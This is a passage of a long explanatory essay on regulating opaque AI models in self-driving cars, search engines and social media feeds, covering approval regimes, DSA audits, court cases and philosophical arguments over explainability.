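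The next UN working group is due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026, in The Hague. It decides by consensus and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. Its terms require rules to be "technology neutral", which could make it hard to agree on a special rule for end-to-end systems.

### Approval before sale

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU since 2022, and the EU's AI Act leaves most vehicle requirements to such approval laws. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises self-driving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

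China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative said the national rules built on the UN draft but were more detailed. For instance, a driverless car that can't continue must turn on its hazard lights and stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how serious the failure is. An inspector can check this on a test track without knowing anything about the AI model.

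Approval lets an authority reject a weak argument before anyone is hurt, but how well this works depends on the reviewers' skill. The Alliance claimed that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the UN draft envisaged. Its members would benefit from lighter review, but the concern is reasonable, since a reviewer needs to understand machine learning and simulation as well as cars. A reviewer without that knowledge may have to take the company's word for much of the evidence.

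The approval process reveals more to the authority than to the public. The Alliance wants everyone who reviews a safety case to sign a confidentiality agreement, with redacted versions for the public where appropriate. When a carmaker buys its driving software from a supplier such as Wayve, British officials have suggested approving the software separately, so that authorities needn't assess it again for every type of vehicle. They also warned that the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that it could be unclear which company was legally responsible.

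### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve them before sale. The standards mostly concern equipment, so a car can meet all of them and still drive badly. In March 2026, for example, the agency proposed exempting automated vehicles without manual controls from its rules on windscreen wipers and defrosters, because no driver needs to see out.

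On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would develop performance requirements for automated driving, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the rules would govern how the cars behave on the road. American law requires tests for such rules to be objective and to let manufacturers ensure that their vehicles comply. This is hard to reconcile with the International Transport Forum's advice to choose some test scenarios at random so that companies can't prepare for them. In January 2025, NHTSA had written that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist".

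Until there are performance standards, NHTSA relies mainly on evidence from cars already on the road. Since 2021, an order has required companies to report certain crashes. Before that, the agency often learned about crashes from the media or the police. Between June and December 2025, it received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. Its discussions with companies since the order was last revised had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026.

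NHTSA has more control over vehicles that need an exemption from its standards, such as those without a steering wheel. It can now attach operating conditions to an exemption and change them as the software develops or problems arise. For example, it might first allow a small, slow service in one district and later let it expand. A robotaxi with ordinary controls can meet the existing standards, so it usually needs no exemption, even if its driving model is just as opaque.

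The agency also began replacing its 2017 guidance in July 2026 with new guidance that will be voluntary. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* describes a plan to publish draft chapters one at a time, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027. The 15 proposed topics include safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and construction zones, but none is specifically about explaining a model's decisions.

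States decide whether and where driverless cars may operate, and some don't allow commercial services. A state that issues permits can restrict a service without knowing why its cars fail, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

Congress has considered limiting these state powers. The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal law devoted to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February 2026 (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Debbie Dingell, one of its two original sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against the draft, though she expected both parties to agree on a law eventually.

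In June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described a separate House proposal for automated trucks and buses. It also reported that the committee responsible for car safety had passed part of its contribution to a highway funding bill. That bill was not expected to reach the House floor until after the August recess, according to *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026). Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

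### Which failures each rule could catch

Known failures show how these methods differ. The table's second column lists problems that each method could plausibly have revealed, although reviewers might still have missed them.

| Method | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the safety management system | Uber's poor supervision of its test operators | A misleading shortcut learned at a well-run company |
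| Review of the safety case | Uber's rule that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions | A situation that neither the company nor the reviewer considered |
| Tests by an authority | Driving into deep water on a fast road, if the tests include it | Faults that appear only when many cars are on the road |
| Crash reports | Several similar collisions in different cities | Cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone |
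| Investigation and recall | A fault that affects a whole fleet | A second cause that remains after the repair |
| State permit conditions | Repeated violations on local roads | Rare dangers that local driving has not yet revealed |

The UN's requirement to record data would help most after a failure. Under the draft guidance, the records must be easy to retrieve through a standard electronic connection. They include when someone switched the system on or off. Investigators can use these times to establish whether a person or the software was driving, but not why the software chose its path.

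### Updated models

A safety case describes one version of the software, but companies retrain their models repeatedly. According to a document on AI from the UN's vehicle work, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems don't keep learning while in use. Retraining a model produces a new version, which the company must validate and verify again. This version also needs its own assessment before the company installs it under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates.

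The tests are worth repeating. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a network with almost identical scores on ordinary photographs could perform very differently on altered ones. An update can also damage a part of the system that nobody meant to change. Waymo's August 2025 software update, for example, caused some cars to start driving past stopped school buses. A new assessment that included school buses might have caught the fault before release.

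Reviews also delay repairs. Waymo's engineers found the school bus fault in October and had updated every affected car by 17 November, so a six-week review would have left the faulty software on the road until about the end of the year. The Alliance similarly objected that extensive documentation can slow improvements.

The Dutch proposal would avoid this delay by having authorities audit how a company controls changes instead of approving each new model. That would be safe only if the company's procedures included repeating the special tests, such as those with school buses, after every retraining. In the United States, a company can already update its cars without federal approval, and it files a recall when the update repairs a safety defect.

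Approval systems also need a way to separate minor updates from those that require a new review. The number of changed weights is a poor guide, because retraining can alter millions of them with little effect on the driving, and a small change to one prediction can affect how a car behaves around a school bus. The UN working group has listed thresholds for system updates as a topic for its next phase.

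## Rules for search engines and feeds: disclosure, audits and liability

Laws on search engines and social media feeds make companies describe their ranking systems, study the harm those systems may cause and, in some cases, pay for harm already caused. No authority approves a ranking model before people use it, so a company can retrain one and release it the same day, without the kind of review regulators are debating for self-driving cars.

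A company can describe an opaque model accurately and still reveal little about how it behaves. The value of each legal tool therefore depends largely on whether it requires someone to test the model's behavior or only to check the company's description.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's main law on ranking is the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

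| Article | Who must comply | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | Publish the main parameters of its recommender system in plain language |
| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess the risks its service creates for society, and reduce them |
| 37 | Very large platforms and search engines | Pay for an independent audit every year |
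| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer at least one version of its recommendations that doesn't use profiling |
| 40 | Very large platforms and search engines | Explain its systems to regulators on request, and give approved researchers access to data |

Profiling means using personal data to predict something about a person, such as which videos they will watch.

### What counts as a main parameter

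The DSA uses the word "parameter" more loosely than engineers do, for whom it means an adjustable number in a model. Under Article 27, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the main parameters must explain why the platform suggests certain information and include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

This is easy to apply to a formula like Google's sum of signals. Page quality could be a main parameter, and its weight would show how much it matters. A single learned model has no such list of criteria, so a company can describe only the model's inputs, its outputs and how the software uses them.

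X's description of its feed covers the model's inputs, the reactions it predicts and, since August 2026, the weight of each reaction. X published it voluntarily and in more detail than Article 27 seems to require. Users can act on this information, for example by no longer replying to posts that make them angry.

The same description would fit models that behave very differently. Suppose one version of the model predicts a 1% chance that a certain teenager will reply to a post about extreme dieting, and the next version predicts 4%. With a weight of 5, the predicted reply adds 0.05 to the post's score in the first version and 0.20 in the second. The teenager may start to see many more such posts, even though the company's disclosure is still accurate. A company can comply with Article 27, which governs the description of the model, without anyone measuring what the model recommends.

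Some descriptions are also false. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which TikTok attached the note "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. Researchers could catch this error because they knew the accounts' full history. A note such as "You watched similar videos" would have been harder to check, because it is true of almost everyone and may have nothing to do with the model's prediction. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites early studies that found significant gaps between the ranking criteria in platforms' documents and what outsiders could observe.

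Article 27 doesn't apply to search engines, but an older EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, requires both platforms and search engines to disclose the main parameters of their rankings. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that this rule exists purely to protect businesses, whereas the DSA mainly protects consumers. A hotel owner might learn from such a disclosure that relevance and page quality matter, but not why her hotel fell from third place to ninth. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

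### What the auditors checked

Solarova and colleagues read four reports from the first round of DSA audits, which appeared in late 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and another accounting firm, KPMG, had audited TikTok. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard whose methods come from financial auditing. They inspected documents, interviewed managers, watched procedures and repeated some of them. These methods suit accounting controls, which should keep working the same way unless someone changes them, but a ranking model may behave differently after it is next retrained.

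The auditors had to establish whether users could really control their recommendations. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, and concluded that the settings had an influence but did not quantify it. In two nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the settings existed and were easy to reach. KPMG wrote that it could not get enough evidence to determine whether TikTok's settings had worked properly throughout the period.

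EY's check of YouTube was the only one of these that clearly tested the system's behaviour, yet TikTok received a negative conclusion and the other services passed. Solarova and colleagues noticed the same pattern elsewhere in the reports. Auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence reached negative conclusions, while those who made unsupported claims reached positive ones. For instance, EY wrote that YouTube distinguished children from adults "with reasonable accuracy" but published no accuracy figures. Four reports by two firms are a small sample, and the confidential versions may contain more evidence. But the companies pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

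An auditor could test the profiling-free version much more directly. She could create three accounts with the same city, language and age, then watch only football videos on accounts A and B and only cookery videos on account C. She would then turn profiling off and compare the first 100 videos that each account receives.

| Pair of accounts | Videos in common if the setting works | Videos in common if it doesn't |
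|---|---|---|
| A and B (same history) | 80 | 80 |
| A and C (different histories) | About 80 | 40 |

The figures are invented. The first pair shows how much two feeds differ by chance, and any further difference between A and C must come from their histories. The auditor can run this test without access to the model. Solarova and colleagues recommend such audits, using software that imitates users, but note that small choices, such as session length, can change the results.

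Article 38 lets people leave the profiled ranking altogether, so it does more than any disclosure to change what they see. It doesn't make that ranking easier to understand or help people who stay with it. It also may not undo the ranking's earlier effects. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to the chronological feed kept following accounts they had found through the ranked one.

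### Risk assessments and rabbit holes

Articles 34 and 35 concern the effects of a service, including illegal content and harm to elections, public health, fundamental rights and children. The DSA requires companies to consider the design of their recommender systems. Each company writes its own assessment, but the Commission can compare it with other evidence.

In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken these rules. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even content about sadness or body image. If someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).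 The Commission believes TikTok neither assessed this effect adequately nor did enough to reduce it. TikTok disputes the findings.

Investigators can measure such an effect without understanding the network. In a simplified version, a user watches every weight-loss video to the end, and each session multiplies the odds that the next video will be about weight loss by a factor g:

odds after k sessions = starting odds × gᵏ

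If 10% of the videos are about weight loss at the start, the odds are 1 to 9. With g = 2, the odds double each session, and the share grows to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64% after four sessions. With g = 1.1, it reaches only 14% after four sessions. Investigators could use test accounts to estimate g before and after TikTok changed its system, and see whether the change had worked.

These two articles can therefore apply to what a model does, but mainly when the Commission investigates. A company's yearly assessment may change little by itself. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, a European Commission press release of 3 December 2026, alleges that the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. Companies may also weaken the remedies they introduce. *Agentic AI* cites a report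 that YouTube designed some of its safeguards in ways that limited their effect on how long people watched.

By late 2026 the Commission had also issued large fines under the DSA, but two of the most prominent had little to do with ranking. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over the design of its blue checkmark, its archive of advertisements and its treatment of researchers who wanted public data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these faults, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The US government has since joined Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The Commission also fined the shopping site AliExpress a record €550 million over unsafe, counterfeit and prohibited products, according to The Munich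 Eye's *EU Imposes Record Fine on AliExpress for Digital Services Act Violations*.

The Commission's cases about feeds are at an earlier stage. Before the finding on rabbit holes, it made preliminary findings about TikTok's addictive design in February 2026 and TikTok's protection of children in July, as AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026) notes. In July it also objected to addictive features of Instagram and Facebook, including personalised recommendations, autoplay and infinite scrolling, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

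Companies must also assess the risks before they release a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on them. This is the closest the DSA comes to approval in advance, but the company carries out the assessment itself. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that these rules should have helped prevent a scandal at X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X's chatbot Grok altered photographs of real people on request and produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The fault was in image generation, not ranking, but the Commission's investigation will show how much it expects companies to find out before release.

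### Data for regulators and researchers

Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic. But the law firm Freshfields warns that technical documents about machine-learning systems are often hard to understand on their own.

The same article gives approved researchers access to non-public data that they need to study risks to society. Researchers could learn more from this data than from an explanation. For example, if a company had randomly given half its users a different version of a feed, researchers could compare what the two groups saw and did. Outsiders usually have to pay volunteers or build browser extensions to run such experiments. Researchers have been able to apply for access since October 2025, but few results are public, so it is too early to judge how well it works.

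The DSA doesn't specify whether the data can include source code. Judging by *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), code alone would leave large gaps. The audit traced decisions backwards through the code X released in 2025 and found 13 places where that code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. To study what those parts do, researchers would need the trained model or records of its output.

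### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act adds little to the DSA's rules on ranking. It places most of its duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit, and ordinary search rankings and feeds aren't on the list. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to add the recommender systems of very large platforms to the list, but the final law left them out. In a thesis on recommender systems, Fabbri asks whether this was a missed opportunity. The Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to the laws on vehicle approval.

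An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems and banned apps that create fake nude images of real people. Neither change brought ranking into the high-risk category. The Act has separate duties for companies that build general-purpose models, such as the Gemini models behind Google's AI-written answers. For most such models, these duties mainly concern documentation and copyright rather than the content of answers.

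### China's algorithm registry

China has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022, and its rules cover search as well as feeds. Companies must tell users the basic principles and main workings of their algorithms. They must also let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels used to describe their interests. Companies may not build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and they must regularly review their models, data and results.

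Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, within ten working days after launch. Companies submit the type of algorithm and their own safety assessment, and the public can read a short description.

Officials can go further, because the rules also let them inspect a company and order changes. However, *TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel agents, points out that the Chinese rules, like several European ones, set no quantitative tests. Inspectors may have their own tests for addictive recommendations, but outsiders have no good way to learn what those tests are or how often companies fail them.

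### Feeds as defective products

In the United States, the main pressure on feeds has come from lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Courts have disagreed about whether it also covers a company's decision to recommend a post. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that it did. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and that Section 230 didn't protect them.

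Lawyers in the 2026 trials avoided much of this dispute by treating the service as a badly designed product. They focused on features such as autoplay, which automatically starts the next video and can keep people watching whatever the video is about. A jury can find such a feature harmful without holding the company responsible for any particular post.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted this argument in the case of a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused to order a new trial, and Meta and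 YouTube appealed in July. A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta in a separate case the day before the Los Angeles verdict, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

In the largest case, a federal judge mostly rejected Meta's attempt to have the states' claims dismissed before trial, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. Less than ten days after the trial began in Oakland in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. Of that, $12 billion is guaranteed, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Including a separate deal in Texas, Meta could pay about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate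 Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

Under the settlement, teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed without personalisation, and Meta will limit their use at night. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. The auditor could use these to test how the service behaves, whereas DSA auditors often relied on documents and settings pages. But the auditor's job is to check whether Meta keeps to the agreed terms, which allow infinite scrolling. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The states must apparently keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and researchers may never see them.

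A jury can decide a negligence case involving an opaque model without establishing why the model recommended a particular video, because it judges the company's conduct and the harm to a person. For the same reason, a verdict gives engineers little guidance about ranking. The Los Angeles verdict did not separate the harm caused by recommendations from the harm caused by autoplay, so a company might remove autoplay and leave its model unchanged. Further trials may clarify how much each contributed. Jury selection for a case against Meta and Snap began in Los Angeles on 28 October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*.

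### Who answers for an AI-written answer

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held that Google is directly liable for the text of its AI Overviews because Google's own model writes it, whereas a link leads to someone else's words. The AI Overviews had falsely connected two local publishers with scams and subscription traps. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the model had confused the publishers with other companies, and the connection did not appear on any of the linked pages. The court issued a temporary injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the claims.

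*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law normally treats a search engine as an indirect participant, which becomes liable for a linked page only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Courts adopted this rule because search engines could not function if they had to check every page in advance. The Munich court decided that this reason doesn't apply to AI Overviews, since people can use the web well without them. It also refused to apply the DSA's protection for companies that host other people's content.

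Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the chance to disprove a false statement does not usually excuse the person who made it. Google's argument was also factually weak, because the linked pages did not contain the false claims and a reader who checked them could only have noticed that support was missing. Google told The Decoder that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate. That may be true, but it does not address the complaint of a publisher whose business an AI Overview has called a scam.

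Vetrugno sees the decision as part of a trend, since courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached related conclusions under other laws. But Frankfurt accepted such liability only in principle, Hamburg's case concerned a chatbot, and the Hamm case can still go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Google also plans to appeal against the Munich ruling, according to TechHelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

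Of all these legal tools, liability for false answers deals most directly with a model's output. The court needed only the text of the answer and evidence that it was false, and Google could not defend itself by showing that nobody knew why the model had written it. Complying with the injunction may be harder. Suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating a false claim each time someone searches for one of the publishers. Over 5,000 searches, the chance that it does so at least once is

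1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Retraining might lower the rate without bringing it to zero. Google could comply more reliably by switching off AI Overviews for searches that name the publishers, much as it blocked the word "gorilla" in Google Photos.

American courts may soon face a similar question. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has sued Google over an AI Overview about its business. Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that someone else provided, but Google would have a hard time arguing that someone else provided a false sentence its own model wrote.

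## Whether good results justify using a system no one can explain

A court can hold Google liable for a false answer without deciding whether Google should use a model that nobody can explain. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated that broader question mostly with examples from medicine, criminal justice and welfare. They disagree about whether good results are enough, whether serious decisions require models that people can understand, and whether companies owe an explanation to the people their systems affect. In practice, many engineers use opaque models within limits that people can check.

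### Drugs that worked before anyone understood them

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made one of the best-known arguments for judging models by their results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Some other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out badly. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false.

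London concludes that when people know little about causes, tested accuracy matters more than an explanation. Suppose a readable model misses 8 of every 100 tumours and an opaque one misses 5. Among 10,000 patients with tumours, the readable model would miss 300 more, and a hospital could justify choosing it only if its benefits outweighed that harm.

London would still restrict opaque models to tasks on which someone has tested them. One network, trained on hospital records, rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have put those patients in danger. The researchers preferred a readable model in which they could correct the weight on asthma. London thinks the case shows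 instead that users must know exactly what a model predicts.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for software that changes. Aspirin is the same chemical every year, so old trials still apply, but a company that retrains its model has something closer to a new drug. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) adds that opacity is tolerable in medicine because trials can measure the results, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. A feed that earns money from people's attention may meet none of these conditions.

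A model's accuracy can also differ from the accuracy of the people who use it. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a model that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the model, they usually kept their own answer. In another experiment, with 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85% accurate model did worse than those with a 75% accurate one because they put in less effort.

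Buijsman thinks explanations would help people judge when to rely on a model, but he acknowledges that the usual explanation methods have made little difference in experiments. He also accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results overall, its results are no reason to object to it. His argument applies to a supervised Tesla, whose driver may stop paying attention after the car makes hundreds of good decisions. It is much weaker for a Waymo robotaxi, because the crash record already measures the whole system, including its remote staff.

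### Whether people can explain themselves

Defenders of opaque models often point out that people can't fully explain their own decisions either. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road can't describe the calculation behind it. People also invent reasons afterwards and sincerely believe them. London argues that doctors' judgments about individual patients often rest on associations they can't state.

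Lazar replies that institutions can explain decisions without knowing anyone's private thoughts. A judge's written ruling states the law, the evidence and the reasoning, and an appeal court can check these even if the judge had some other motive. His reply works better for judges than for drivers, who don't write down a reason for each turn. Society lets people drive because they have passed a test, and it holds them responsible for breaking the rules. Society could treat a driving model in much the same way.

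But a driving test designed for people may not be enough for a network. Examiners know roughly which mistakes people make, and they can assume that someone who handles ordinary junctions can also tell the moon from a traffic light. Buijsman notes that Tesla's software once mistook a full moon for an amber light and slowed cars down on the highway. The comparison with human drivers therefore justifies accepting some opacity, but networks need much broader testing than people do.

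### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the assumption that models people can understand must be less accurate. She draws on her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where her team's most accurate models were simple ones. On a fixed set of data, the accuracy of different methods differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results mattered more, because it helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions.

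She also discusses COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is about as accurate. The longer list also creates more chances for mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 factors with a 1% chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one error in a form is

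1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

If Rudin is right about a particular task, London's argument doesn't apply to it, because a readable model would be just as accurate. Studies comparing additive models with neural networks mostly support Rudin for spreadsheet data.

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations partly on logical grounds. An explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. For example, an explanation could predict COMPAS scores fairly well from race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A defendant who read it would get a false account of the decision.

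Rudin's argument proves less than she suggests, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Pomerleau found that his van swerved because the roadside grass had disappeared. That explanation was true and useful, even though it left out almost everything about the network. Rudin's objection is strongest against an explanation offered as a substitute for the whole model.

Driving also poses a problem for her argument. She argues that engineers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but no robotaxi company carries passengers with a fully interpretable model. A strict ban on opaque models would therefore take robotaxis off the road. Waymo's own comparison implies that human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes over the 271 million miles its robotaxis drove.

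Rudin's rule is harder to apply to search and feeds because it covers only high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) lists online advertising among the low-stakes uses that machine learning was developed for. Most searches are also low-stakes, but some are not. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's opaque model. A reliable answer mattered far more to someone deciding whether to go outside than to someone looking for a restaurant.

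### Reasons owed to the people affected

Even an accurate system can leave people unable to respond to its decisions. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the example of Washington, D.C., which introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate teachers and used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. The dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Without an explanation, a teacher can't work out how to improve her rating, challenge a mistake or argue that the measure is unfair. Vredenburgh calls these abilities informed self-advocacy. She argues that powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid owe them explanations.

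The right she proposes is fairly modest. An institution would have to give people its general rules and the reasons for them, along with free expert help, but it would not have to trace each computation. Australia's automated welfare debt system, known as Robodebt, shows how useful it can be to know the general rule. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 with no earnings. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their debts were wrong.

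However, people wrote Robodebt's rule, so the problem was secrecy. If a neural network had predicted the debts, there might have been no such rule to publish. Vredenburgh suggests that institutions can explain a complex model through a simpler one that gives similar answers, a practice Rudin criticises. She would forbid opaque systems that impose serious harms or withhold what people are entitled to, if people can't learn how to comply with the rules. She would allow vaguer explanations when a system distributes benefits, and no explanation when little is at stake.

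Recent critics doubt that people have a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to provide or a poor way to secure what people need. For example, a person may benefit more from an audit if it can find unfair decisions more reliably. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare to support a general right.

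Cordasco and Véliz (Journal of Business Ethics, 2026) raise a different objection, that in some decisions people have to discover the right criteria as they go. An editor may recognise a good novel without being able to say beforehand what would make it good. If she had to choose by criteria that authors could check, she might choose worse books. They conclude that informed self-advocacy can't by itself justify a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require a full one. Their objection fits web search well, since nobody has a complete list of what makes a page a good answer.

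*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers who rely on an opaque system may fail in their duty to give a person's case the consideration it deserves. This failure could be morally wrong even if the person never asks for an explanation.

Lazar is more concerned with power. He imagines a town whose computer secretly appoints 1,000 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of its choices. The next day a constable orders someone to pick up litter but can't prove he has any authority. The order may be sensible, but the person has no more reason to obey it than if a stranger had given it. Lazar concludes that good results don't make power legitimate unless the public can find out whether the right people are using it in the right way. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes the related point that accurate decisions look arbitrary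 to people who can't learn the reasons for them.

*Lecture I* (Lazar, 2024) extends this concern to search engines and social media, which shape how people communicate and what they find. Lazar doesn't want to abolish this power, because somebody has to organise the information. He argues that companies owe explanations mainly to the political community, so they can give sensitive details to its representatives in private. This is his response to the objection that advertisers would exploit a detailed explanation of a search ranking.

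Much of what Lazar wants explained is secret rather than unknown. Even without knowing what the numbers in DeepRank mean, Google could tell a regulator what data it used to train a model, what it trained the model to optimise, who approved it and whether small changes to a page greatly affect its ranking. But Lazar also wants to know whether a system decides for the right reasons, and experiments can answer that only in part. His argument is therefore stronger against keeping this information secret than against using systems no one can explain.

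### Opaque models within limits

Engineers often accept that they can't explain a model and instead restrict what it can do. Google combines learned signals with ones its engineers understand, and Waymo checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Companies also release new software in stages and watch for problems.

Buijsman defends a stricter version of this approach, in which people can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque model. One health insurer used a model to screen claims. It paid those with high scores automatically and sent the rest to employees, who assessed them without seeing the model's advice. An employee who rejected a claim could therefore give the claimant reasons. The model could still make mistakes, but it could not reject a claim by itself.

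*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

This division of work is hard to copy in a car. An insurer can leave a difficult claim for an employee to assess the next day, but a robotaxi has to steer immediately, and even stopping can be dangerous. Its limits must therefore work automatically. Engineers can specify a minimum distance from a pedestrian or a maximum speed, but they can't write a limit for a danger nobody has imagined. Monitoring and staged release can reveal some of those dangers early.

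Limits are even harder to set for a feed. Engineers can block a banned word or reduce the weight on replies, but software can't directly check a rule like "don't make people more hostile". Someone must first choose a measure of hostility and decide how much is acceptable. If the company makes those choices in secret, Lazar's objection applies to the limits as well as to the model.

### Where the arguments part

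London's argument depends on measuring results, and past results are a poor guide when errors are shared. Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on any given day, so together they average one crash a day. Now suppose 1,000 robotaxis share a fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of making them all crash. The long-run average is the same, but the fleet has a 69% chance (0.999³⁶⁵) of going a year without a crash. A year without a crash would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety for the robotaxis than for the human drivers.

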